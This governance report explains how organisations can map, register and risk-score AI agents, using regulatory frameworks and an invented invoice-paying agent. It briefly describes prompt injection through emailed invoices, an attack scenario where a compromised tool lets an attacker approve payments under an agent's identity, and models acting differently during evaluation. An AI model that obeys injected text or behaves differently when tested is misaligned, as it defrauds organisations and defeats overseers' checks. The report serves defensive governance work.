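# Governing AI agents as a critical system: mapping where they touch money, people, obligations and security

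## What it means to treat AI agents as a critical system

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions towards a goal over several steps. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and handle office paperwork, and some agents also make payments or update customer databases. Often no one checks each step. Treating agents as a critical system means governing them the way banks, power plants and government departments govern the things whose failure they most need to prevent. This involves finding out where failure would do the most harm, tracing what could cause it there, and putting the strictest limits in those places.

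There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists common features, such as planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps, with some independence, towards a goal that a user has set. Agents built around language models are recent, but software agents that follow fixed rules are much older. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the AI company OpenAI, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if its goal and surroundings are more complex, if it is more adaptable, and if it works more independently of supervision. When the paper was written, GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. One of the paper's seven proposed practices,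 limiting what an agent can do and requiring approval for some of its actions, is now standard advice.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Instructions set out the agent's role and the constraints on its behaviour. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. A tool is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself, such as a file, a database or a payment service. Permissions determine what each tool may do, and to which systems.

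An agent's run typically begins when someone sets a goal. The model reads the goal, its instructions and anything supplied from memory, then writes out a next step, often a request to call a tool with specific inputs. Ordinary software outside the model checks the request against the agent's permissions and carries it out. The result comes back as text for the model to read, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or something stops it. Even when an agent makes a payment, the model only produces text, and other software turns that text into a transaction. The point where that software receives the request is therefore a natural place for a control.

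Many agents access their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server offers one or more tools to the agents that connect to it. Computer use agents instead have a browser and a computer as their main tool, and can do most of what a person could do by clicking and typing.

A chatbot's mistake usually causes harm only if somebody relies on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake. IMDA points out that the underlying faults are already familiar in language models, which invent facts, show bias and are vulnerable to prompt injection (hidden or hostile text that an agent reads and treats as an instruction). When an agent has tools, an invented fact can lead it to call the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong input. One hallucinated stock figure early in a supply chain can cause a series of bad orders later on. Shavit and colleagues imagined a user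 who asks an agent for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan.

An AI agent can cause harm without malfunctioning. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, Sharma describes a hypothetical procurement agent that renegotiates prices so effectively that a critical supplier collapses. Sharma considers the true failure mode of agents to be competent pursuit of a flawed measure, more than breakdown. The piece offers no data for that ranking, but the example shows why checking an agent for errors will not catch every harm.

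### Action space, autonomy and reversibility

An agent's action space is everything its tools and their permissions allow it to do. Its autonomy is how far it decides its own steps without a person directing or approving them. People often confuse the two, and IMDA uses four versions of a software engineering agent to distinguish them.

| | Less autonomy | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller action space** | Sees lists of files, but needs approval to open one; cannot write files or use the web | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach outside systems |
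| **Larger action space** | Uses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure | Uses the web, writes and tests code, and deploys it unaided |

A single scale from "assistant" to "autonomous" would rank some agents the wrong way round for many purposes. An agent that reads every file to find a fault, without supervision, would rank as more autonomous than one that changes files under supervision, even though it can't alter anything. The supervised agent could do a great deal of damage, and the only safeguard may be one person checking each step.

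Action space and autonomy also have different remedies. Removing a tool, or limiting it to read-only access, shrinks the action space. Stricter procedures reduce autonomy, as do approval points, where the agent must stop until a person agrees. In its list of risk factors, IMDA counts the scope of an agent's actions towards the severity of a possible harm and autonomy towards its likelihood. Access to external systems counts towards both, since an agent with such access can leak data and take in hostile text.

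Reversibility is whether the organisation can undo an action, at what cost and how quickly. An agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but it cannot recall an email that an outside party has already read. A sale or a contract is harder still to undo, because other obligations start to depend on it. Reversibility therefore depends as much on what happens outside the software as on the software itself. A database administrator may restore a deleted record in minutes, but that does not help a customer whom the company has already turned away because the record was missing.

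### What "critical" means in older practice

Regulators used the idea of a critical function well before anyone deployed today's AI agents. They start with the functions whose failure would do the most harm and then trace what those functions rely on, so even a mundane component can matter a great deal if enough depends on it.

US federal agencies have worked this way since 2004, under a standard that specialists call FIPS 199, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), an agency takes each type of information in a system and asks how bad it would be to lose its confidentiality (someone sees it who should not), its integrity (someone wrongly changes or destroys it) or its availability (people cannot get at it). The answer is low for a limited adverse effect, moderate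 for a serious one and high for a severe or catastrophic one, such as major financial loss, loss of life or the inability to perform a primary function. The system as a whole then takes the highest value found for each objective:

level(system, objective) = the maximum of level(information type, objective) over all information types in the system.

NIST's example is a system for large purchases. It holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and routine administrative information, rated low for all three. The whole system gets the same ratings as the contract information, because the routine information doesn't lower them. NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), a bulletin on the standard, recommends that an agency choose its controls only after this step.

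The same rule suits agents. If an agent has nine harmless tools and one that releases payments, the payment tool should set its rating. But NIST rated only the information that programs act on. It noted that agencies could categorise running programs too, but left them out for simplicity, assuming that the information would give a good enough worst case. That assumption looks weak for agents, because the main concern is what the program does.

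British financial regulators apply the method to services. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects each firm to identify a relatively short list of "important business services", those whose disruption could threaten the firm's soundness, its policyholders or, for some firms, the country's financial stability. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) focuses on customers, and its *Operational Resilience Instrument 2021* (2021) defines these services to include any whose disruption could cause clients intolerable harm. *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, the relevant chapter of the FCA's rulebook, lists factors that firms should weigh, including the number of clients, the sensitivity of the data and whether a disruption would breach a legal duty.

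Once a firm has made the list, it must map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each service. An internal function such as payroll does not belong on the list, but the firm must include it in the map if a listed service cannot run without it. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives the example of a trade that needs clearance from the risk department. The service is trade execution, and the clearance process has to be resilient because trading stops without it. An agent that performed the clearance would therefore be as important as the trade.

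The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, puts similar duties on financial firms. It counts a function as "critical or important" if disrupting it would materially harm the firm's financial performance or the soundness or continuity of its services, or if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially harm the firm's compliance with financial services law. Firms must document the business functions that rely on information technology and the assets that support them, and must map how those assets depend on one another. In DORA's register, firms list their contracts with technology suppliers and mark those that support a critical or important function. A firm that runs its operations on a supplier's technology stays fully responsible for its own obligations, which matters to anyone who rents an agent from a vendor.

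Treating agents as a critical system is useful because it means starting with the organisation's functions and asking which agents can reach, for example, the payment run or the customer records. These may include a minor scheduling agent, which an organisation could overlook if it started with its agents, because it would tend to look hardest at the most capable or the most widely used.

Operational resilience is an imperfect fit for AI agents because much of it guards against a service stopping, whereas an agent may keep a service running and do the wrong thing with it. The older rules do allow for this problem. Integrity is one of NIST's three objectives, and DORA's definition includes defective performance. The Prudential Regulation Authority does not consider a service acceptably resilient if it continues with insufficient integrity, and it accepts that suspending a service is sometimes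 less harmful than continuing it.

### Money, people, obligations and security

The harm an agent can do fits fairly well into four categories. Some actions move or commit money. Some affect a person, through a hiring decision, a medical appointment or the disclosure of private data. Some create or breach an obligation, as when an agent accepts a supplier's terms. Others affect security in NIST's broad sense, which covers damage to data and loss of service as well as break-ins, and so includes an agent deleting a production database. A high-stakes point is any place where an agent's action can have one of these effects.

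A single action by an AI agent can have several kinds of consequence. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a scenario about a procurement agent. For convenience, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains access to everything the agent can reach, alters contracts and approves payments. The security failure becomes a financial and legal one too, and a finance team looking only at payment limits, or a legal team looking only at contract templates, would see only part of it.

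None of the standards and guides described so far divides risks into exactly these four areas. IMDA lists five types of risk: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. These types mostly describe how something goes wrong rather than what it affects, which is the basis of the four areas. IMDA's suggested triggers for human approval are closer to the four areas because they include payments, sensitive data and actions that may create liability, but they also include irreversible and unusual behaviour of any kind. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort risks mainly by source, such as excess privileges or poor configuration. The closest parallel dates from 2004, when NIST tied its impact levels to an organisation's mission, assets, legal responsibilities, day-to-day functions and duty to protect individuals.

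The four areas are a way to organize the work and have no official standing. They are useful because each matches a group of people who already know the rules: finance staff, those who deal with customers and employees, lawyers, and security engineers. Reputation, which the older rules mention, has no area of its own, so reputational damage is covered only as a result of harm in the four areas.

### The objection from unpredictability

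Engineers who certify a railway signal or an aircraft part can usually rely on components that behave the same way under the same conditions. They test each component, estimate how often it fails and combine the estimates into one for the whole system. This procedure fails at the first step with agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may act differently when given an identical prompt, because the model's output is partly random and the agent's context and surroundings change. Models may also behave differently during an evaluation, which weakens the evidence from testing. IMDA adds that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when several agents work together.

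A sceptic could conclude that the comparison makes agents seem more reliable than they are, and that a component nobody can certify does not belong in a critical system. The security agencies partly agree, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

The resilience rules offer a good reply, though, because firms can apply them without estimating the probability of failure. British firms must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption they could bear and must include a measure of time. The Prudential Regulation Authority tells them to assume that disruption will occur and to ignore its cause and probability when they set the tolerance. The agencies reason about AI agents in the same way. They assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and they put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

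In practice, this means requiring predictability from the systems around the model rather than from the model itself, an approach IMDA calls bounding "by design". For example, an access control can prevent an agent from calling a tool, whereas an agent that is only instructed not to call it may do so anyway. The access control is conventional software, so engineers can test it in the usual way.

The reply is strongest for actions that the agent has no means of taking. It is weaker for actions the agent is permitted to take, because an agent with authority to pay suppliers can pay the wrong one without crossing any boundary. For a computer use agent, the boundary may include nearly everything an employee could do at a keyboard. IMDA accepts that some risk always remains and leaves each organisation to judge whether it is tolerable.

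A tolerance measured in hours is also not much use if nobody knows when the problem began. Somebody normally notices when a banking service goes down, so the start time is known. In the agencies' procurement scenario, however, the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late. The Prudential Regulation Authority already lets firms add the volume or value of transactions to the time limit. Those measures probably deserve more weight for agents, because a cap on value applies whether or not anyone has noticed the problem.

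### Agents within existing security frameworks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should handle the security of agents within their established cyber security frameworks rather than set up a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems, so the same security principles apply. These include layered defences, control of identity and access, continuous monitoring and planned responses to incidents. They also include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and the procurement agent in the scenario clearly had more than that.

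The argument is persuasive but incomplete. A separate AI team with its own controls could easily miss the ordinary weakness, such as a stolen password or an unreviewed permission, through which an attacker reaches the agent. Similar reasoning would keep payment controls with finance and contract authority with the lawyers. But the agencies also concede that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and that the tools and standards for securing agents are immature. IMDA observes, for example, that current authentication systems typically assume one individual behind each identity, and that they work poorly for agents that act for several people with different permissions or start their own sub-agents.

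## Finding the agents and keeping a register of them

An organisation can control only the agents it knows about. An agent register lists them, with each agent's owner, purpose, tools, permissions and status. Many organisations could not produce a complete register, according to *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), a column from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research.

### How many agents go unlisted

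The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. 82% said their organisation had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

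The Alliance's headline claim that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents is stronger than the answers support. The figure would include an organisation that found one stray agent and removed it, but not one that never looked. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls AI systems, cites the figure but advises treating it as rough.

The survey also suggests that organisations take more care over launching agents than retiring them. Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* (2026) also reports that 59% clearly document what their agents are for and 68% review permissions, but only about a fifth have a formal process for retiring an agent, and an agent that nobody retires keeps its access. Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), which covers a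 different survey, reports that 78% of organisations lack policies for creating AI identities. The Alliance ran that survey with Oasis Security, which also sells tools in this market.

### How to look for them

Respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting (51%) and on language model platforms (47%), followed by bought software with built-in automation and developer-made workflows (40% each). The Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* argues that a single review board or ticketing process cannot cover all of these places. A search therefore needs several methods, each picking up a different trace.

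Sign-in and access-grant logs are a good starting point because most organisations already keep them. When an employee connects an outside application to a company mailbox, the sign-in system records who approved it, which application it was and what it may read or change. These records reveal agents that staff have connected themselves, but don't distinguish them from ordinary applications. They also miss agents that work through an employee's own browser session, because the log then contains only the employee's name.

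Agents that developers build in-house usually sign in with a service account or an API key. A service account is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person, and an API key is a secret string that a program presents instead of a password. Cloud platforms can list both, often with the date of last use, and scanning software can search code for keys left in it. A program that holds one key to a model provider and another to a company system is likely to be an agent. This method works badly when several programs share a key, because they appear as a single entry in the list. It also misses keys that employees have bought privately.

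Network gateways, through which traffic leaves the organisation, can detect calls to the known addresses of model providers. This catches unapproved experiments on office machines, even those that don't use a company account. But the calls could come from a chatbot or an agent, and encryption usually hides the difference. If a supplier runs the agent on its own servers, the agent's calls to the model don't pass through the organisation's gateway.

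Investigators can locate an agent from logs, keys and network traffic without learning much about what it can do. They can often learn much of this from its MCP connections, because settings files on laptops and servers name the MCP servers an agent uses, and each server publishes a list of its tools. These files are worth checking even where the organisation logs all its network traffic, because some MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent and network logs can miss them. Checking MCP connections will not find agents that call tools without MCP, or most computer use agents.

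By searching card statements, cloud bills and contracts for model providers and agent vendors, finance staff can find services that leave no technical trace inside the organisation, although they will miss free tools and features included in existing subscriptions. Contracts are hard to search because they may specify a result without mentioning AI, as procurement officials explained in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). IRS officials did not know that ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI. An official who had tried keyword searches still thought them feasible, and GAO suggested choosing the search terms with the agency's AI governance team.

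Staff interviews can reveal what an agent is for and who would notice if it stopped, neither of which is recorded in logs. But people leave out tools they don't think are covered. The IRS officials responsible for unlisted tools from contractors knew the agency had a process for governing AI, but not that it applied to those tools. An interviewer will probably learn more by asking which tasks now happen without anyone doing them than by asking who uses an AI agent. Promising not to punish people who come forward should also help.

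Agents built into bought software are easy to overlook, because a supplier can add one to a product that the organisation approved years ago. Someone has to check each major product's administration settings, read its release notes and ask the supplier what the software can do on its own. INFORMS recommends asking every AI vendor that question. The supplier may not answer candidly, and the answer may be out of date after the next release.

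The search can also start from the organisation's critical functions. For payments, staff would list every account that can schedule or release a payment, then identify which ones belong to programs. The list is usually short, and it will include even an agent that every other search has missed, provided the agent has its own account. Several methods may find the same agent, so staff should match the results by account or key before counting them.

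### What an entry should record

A register entry should let someone who knows nothing about an agent work out what it is for, what it could do and how to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose four minimum requirements: a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. They reason that an agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who gave the instruction has moved on.

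Other guides suggest further fields. Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether the agent has a unique identity, and whether its access is specific to the task or copied from its owner's. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for Australian directors, recommends that people without specialised technical knowledge be able to stop an agent immediately, and that this be tested like any other business continuity measure.

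The entry below is for an invented agent that handles supplier invoices at an invented manufacturer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Identifier and status** | AG-014; live since 7 September 2026 |
| **Owner** | Helen Osei, accounts payable manager |
| **Purpose** | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and schedule the correct ones for payment |
| **Model and version** | Language model from an outside provider, fixed at the August 2026 version |
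| **Tools** | Read the invoice mailbox; look up purchase orders; look up and edit supplier records; schedule payments; email suppliers |
| **Data** | Invoices, purchase orders, supplier contacts and bank details |
| **Permissions** | Mailbox and purchase orders: read only. Supplier records: read and edit every field. Payments: add to Friday's payment run, with no limit on amount. Email: send to any supplier on record |
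| **Who may instruct it** | Four accounts payable clerks. It also reads text from anyone who emails the invoice address |
| **Suppliers** | The model provider; the accounting software company, which runs the MCP server |
| **Identity** | Its own service account and certificate; no shared keys |
| **Expiry date** | 5 March 2027 |
| **How to stop it** | The IT service desk disables the service account at any hour, then a clerk checks the payments already scheduled. Last tested 12 October 2026 |

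Nothing in the entry's stated purpose requires the agent to change a supplier's bank details, but its permission to edit supplier records allows this. Someone may have granted the permission so that the agent could correct addresses. Listing a one-line purpose beside the permissions makes the mismatch easy to spot, and Osei has to narrow the permission or justify it. Scoring how much harm the permission could do comes later and depends on the register listing it.

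Two of the fields are easy to fill in incompletely. Only the clerks may instruct the agent, but any outsider who emails an invoice can give it text to read, which makes prompt injection possible. Disabling the service account stops new actions but doesn't cancel payments the agent has already scheduled.

An organisation also needs a rule for what counts as one agent. GAO criticised the IRS for using a single entry to cover both a tool that translates computer code and a chatbot that answers questions about code. It also objected to a single entry for a tool that had begun in research and spread to audit selection in two other units. IRS officials replied that each entry served a single goal. GAO's approach suits agents better. A copy of the invoice agent at a subsidiary should have its own entry because it would have a different owner, different suppliers and perhaps different permissions.

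### Turning the list into a control

A register restricts agents only if other systems depend on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificate, and tying that identity to an authorised role in a trusted registry. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is missing from the registry, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running.

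Suppose the invoice agent asks to schedule a payment. Software in front of the accounting system verifies the agent's certificate and looks up its register entry, AG-014. It confirms that the entry is live, has not expired and covers scheduling payments. If any check fails, it rejects the request. A developer's experimental copy of the agent, with no entry of its own, could not schedule a payment even if its code were identical.

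The agencies want a check like this on every request. If software checks permissions only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

Binding identities to the register works only at systems that consult it, and some older systems may be unable to. An agent that uses an employee's login also passes as the employee. This problem seems widespread. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) found that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. An attacker who steals a listed agent's key can use that agent's access, and an agent may start sub-agents that the operators can't see.

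Refusing unlisted agents can also cause harm, because some may be doing work the business relies on. A cautious organisation could first log the requests it would have refused and trace each one to an owner. It could then start refusing unlisted agents one system at a time, beginning with the systems that handle payments or security settings.

Reconciliation is the regular comparison of R, the set of agents in the register, with L, the set of agents that a fresh search finds running.

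- **In L but not in R:** the agent is unlisted. Staff block it, or restrict it while they look for its owner.
- **In R but not in L:** the agent has probably finished its work. Staff confirm this, revoke its keys and mark it as retired.
- **In both:** staff compare the details. A tool, permission or model version that differs from the entry is a change that nobody recorded.

The agencies recommend doing this periodically but set no interval. Software can compare accounts and keys every day, while interviews and questions to suppliers might happen twice a year. L contains only what the search methods can find, so a perfect match does not rule out unlisted agents.

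### What makes an entry go stale

Agents tend to gain permissions one at a time. A team adds a capability for one workflow, the agent can then use it in every other task, and nobody reviews the combined permissions. INFORMS calls this "autonomy creep." The invoice agent, for example, might gain a tool for creating supplier records so that it can deal with first-time suppliers. Together with its existing permission to schedule payments, that tool would let the agent pay a company that no employee has approved.

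Some changes happen outside the organisation. The accounting software company could add a tool to its MCP server, and the agent might be able to use it without anyone at the manufacturer changing anything. Evans and colleagues warn that model providers may update a model without notice, which can change how an agent behaves. They want contracts to require notice. Fixing the model version, as in the example entry, helps until the provider withdraws that version.

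Owners also leave, sometimes many at once. After staff cuts in 2025, officials in one IRS research unit said they had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The simplest safeguard is to link the register to the personnel system, so that an owner's departure sets a deadline for naming a replacement. If nobody takes the agent on by then, the organisation suspends it.

Evans and colleagues would reassess an agent after a material change in its function, predictability, operating environment, scope or autonomy, and they emphasize the last three. By that standard, the invoice agent needs a review before it gains a tool or wider access, takes instructions from another department, moves to a new model or starts acting without a check that a clerk used to make. If a change only corrects the register entry or narrows the agent's access, updating the entry is enough.

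### The US federal inventories

The US government has kept public inventories of its AI for several years, although they list uses of AI rather than agents. An executive order first required them in December 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules and publishes the combined inventories.

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reported that agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of them. GovExec put the growth since 2024 at 105%, from 1,757 uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gave a lower figure because the government had since revised the 2024 total to 2,133. Part of the growth also comes from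 more complete reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed mainly to research uses it had not previously reported.

Some gaps in the inventory are deliberate, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic research. Agencies may also report 20 common commercial uses collectively, including booking travel accommodation and managing security controls, unless a particular use is high-impact. Collective reporting reduces the workload, but it would be a poor model for an agent register, because an organisation would want a separate entry for any agent that can change security settings. OMB's fields cover the problem the AI should solve, the vendor and the use of personal information, but not tools, permissions or an expiry date.

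Other gaps exist because agencies don't follow the rules. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory and found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required risk management information. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. An earlier GAO review found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories.

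GAO's audit of the IRS goes into the most detail. The IRS's first public list, in August 2022, had 10 AI uses, and its internal inventory had 126 active ones by June 2025. GAO found at least one flaw in 62 entries, such as a missing status or an incomplete list of the business units involved. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. Some took years to appear. The IRS began work on a tool for spotting insider threats in November 2022 but did not list it until June 2025. Several tools that help investigators build criminal cases were missing altogether. GAO sells no discovery software, so its findings are better evidence of incomplete lists than the vendors' surveys are. However, the audit concerns a single agency and covers AI in general rather than agents specifically.

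### Whether registers become paperwork

A sceptic could conclude from the federal experience that registers become forms people fill in to satisfy someone else. The IRS suspended its quality checks in early 2025 because it had lost staff, and then accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none. That is reasonable, but the people using the tools had little reason to keep the inventory accurate, because unlisted tools worked as well as listed ones.

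Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate this objection. Organisations often adopt procedures that look legitimate and then carry on as before, and if a record can change nothing, they write, "the name is decoration". Automatic expiry is the strongest part of their answer because it changes what happens when people do nothing. An agent that everyone has forgotten would keep running under an ordinary register, but it stops if the access system enforces an expiry date, so the owner of a useful agent has a reason to keep its entry up to date.

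The paper supports the idea with older practices, such as powers of attorney and laws that lapse unless a legislature renews them, but its authors have not tested it on agents. They acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not establish that their measures will work. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions.

Expiry can also stop an agent that is still needed. If Osei is on leave and misses the renewal date, the invoice agent stops, and suppliers may go unpaid that Friday. Early warnings, a deputy who can renew and a manual way to make the payments would reduce that risk.

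Owners may also renew out of habit, which is harder to prevent and would turn renewal into more paperwork. The renewal notice could list what the agent has done since the last one, and any permission the agent has not used could be removed unless the owner asks to keep it. If the invoice agent had edited forty addresses and no bank details, Osei would lose nothing by removing its access to bank details. Reviewing the notice takes a few minutes for one agent, but someone who owned two hundred would probably approve them all without reading, so an organisation should also limit how many agents one person can own.

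## Working out what each agent can do and how much is at stake

The register records which tools an agent has, and an action map adds which high-stakes points the agent can reach with them, and how. At least two people should draw the map, including the agent's owner, who knows what the work is for, and an engineer who can check the permissions. They describe each tool, link each action to money, people, obligations or security, and score how much harm a wrong use could cause. Then they look for sequences in which harmless steps lead to a harmful one.

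### Describing the tools

The list should name functions rather than products. The invoice agent's register entry lists five tools, but one of them, "look up and edit supplier records", covers two functions with very different stakes, so the map needs at least six lines.

Each function then goes into one of three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or plan with it, and action tools directly change something outside the agent. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) took these classes from a US government taxonomy and applied them to public tools. Perception tools also belong on the map because they bring in hostile text and private data, which can make a later action dangerous.

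The next column records whether the agent can only read a system or can also write to it. This depends on both the tool and the account it uses. A function built to edit records can't edit anything if its account is read-only, but a lookup function may sign in with an account that can also write, and anyone who steals that account's key can then read and write.

The last descriptive column separates narrow tools from general-purpose ones. A narrow tool works in one defined environment, like the tool the invoice agent uses to add a payment to the accounting system. A general-purpose tool, such as a web browser or a tool that runs any code, works in an open environment.

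Engineers should test these properties rather than copy the supplier's description of them. An MCP server can attach labels that describe its tools, but Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that these labels are minimal and optional, and that the MCP standard advises treating tools as untrusted. Engineers will get a better answer by using the agent's account to try to change a record in a test copy of the system.

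### Scoring the actions

The team writes down which of the four areas each action could affect if the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. Many actions affect more than one area. By emailing a supplier, the invoice agent could accept new terms, reveal another supplier's prices or pass on somebody's personal details.

The team then gives each action four scores:

- **Severity:** how much harm one wrong use could do.
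- **Reversibility:** how easily the organisation can undo the effect.
- **Scale:** how often the agent takes the action, and how many people or transactions each use affects.
- **Autonomy:** whether a person sees the action before it takes effect.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Here, scale and autonomy partly substitute for likelihood, because few organisations have enough experience with an agent to estimate how often it will fail. An action that happens thousands of times has more chances to go wrong, and a mistake is more likely to take effect if nobody is supervising the agent.

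Reversibility is the easiest of the four to misjudge. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, gives default scores for how irreversible an action is, from 0 to 1. Reading scores 0, adding to a database that can roll back the change scores 0.20, sending an external message 0.80, making a committed payment 0.90 and permanently deleting something 1. The paper recommends that organisations override these defaults where backups or approval steps change how reversible an action is. The high score for messages is useful because people rarely think of an email as almost as final as a payment.

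But those defaults describe the technical operation, not its consequences. Editing a supplier's bank details would score about 0.20, although restoring the old account number does not recover money that a payment run has already sent. The team should therefore score the effect as it would stand when someone would probably notice the change. *POLAR* (2026) treats an unrecoverable action as a worse failure than a wrong answer, and the safety check it describes blocks agents' tool calls that have no acceptable way to recover. Asking "what would we do to reverse this?" is also a good test when mapping agents, provided the answer covers the money as well as the record.

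*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy. At level 1, a person approves every action. At level 2, the action goes ahead after a delay unless somebody intervenes. At level 3, a person reviews logs daily, at level 4 a person reviews only exceptions, and at level 5 no one reviews individual actions. The protection each level gives depends on the action. A person reviewing logs daily could catch a wrong payment on Tuesday, before Friday's payment run, but would find a wrong email to a supplier only after the supplier had read it.

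IMDA describes how the technology company Dayos scored its IT support tickets before letting an agent handle them. For each type of ticket, staff asked how bad a mistake would be, whether they could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. They rated about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, as low in severity and fully reversible. They rated another 30% as moderate and judged 10%, including production deployments and permission changes, too risky for the agent to handle.

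The method is simple enough to copy, but some of the ratings seem to understate the risk. An access request can result in a permission change, so similar actions may have been placed in both the lowest and highest tiers under different names. If an impostor obtains a password reset, staff can reverse the reset but can't undo the exposure of whatever the impostor has already read. Rating each action rather than each type of request would reveal both problems.

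### The invoice agent's scores

The table scores the invented invoice agent, assuming that no clerk approves its actions one by one. All its figures are invented too.

| Action | Areas | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule a payment** | Money, obligations | Moderate: one invoice, $1,500 on average | Good until Friday's run; then depends on who received it | 2,000 a month | High |
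| **Edit bank details** | Money, security | High: diverts every later payment to that supplier | Good for the record; poor for money already sent | Rare | High |
| **Edit other supplier details** | People, money | Moderate: a false contact address could send queries to a fraudster | Good if noticed early | A few a month | High |
| **Email a supplier** | People, obligations, security | Moderate: could disclose data or accept terms | Poor once someone has read it | 300 a month | High |
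| **Read the mailbox, orders and records** | None directly | Low alone | Nothing to undo | Every invoice | High |

The agent pays 2,000 invoices a month, worth $3 million in total. If it gets 0.5% of them wrong, it makes 10 wrong payments, worth $15,000. Many of these would be duplicates or wrong amounts sent to suppliers the manufacturer deals with every week, who can return the money or deduct it from the next bill. If staff recover 80%, the monthly loss is:

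2,000 × 0.005 × $1,500 × (1 − 0.8) = $3,000.

If the agent wrongly changes the bank details of a supplier that is owed $120,000 a month, every later payment goes to the wrong account until somebody notices, even if the agent matched and scheduled it correctly. The supplier may not complain until its invoices are overdue. If that takes a month and the money can't be recovered, one edit costs $120,000, as much as 40 months of ordinary payment errors.

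The edit is the more expensive risk if it goes wrong more often than once in 40 months. If staff recovered none of the wrong payments, the threshold would be once in eight months. These break-even figures are more useful than a guess at the true error rate, because Helen Osei, the agent's owner, can ask whether anyone would bet on the agent going wrong less often than that. The true error rate is also hard to learn from testing when there are attackers, because an agent might handle a thousand genuine changes correctly and still obey one well-written fraudulent email, and the fraudster can keep trying.

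The rare edit therefore deserves more attention than the frequent payment. However, a payment could be far larger than the average invoice because the agent's permission has no limit on amount. A misplaced decimal point could turn a $1,500 payment into one of $150,000. Until somebody sets a limit, the possible loss from a single payment depends on the account balance.

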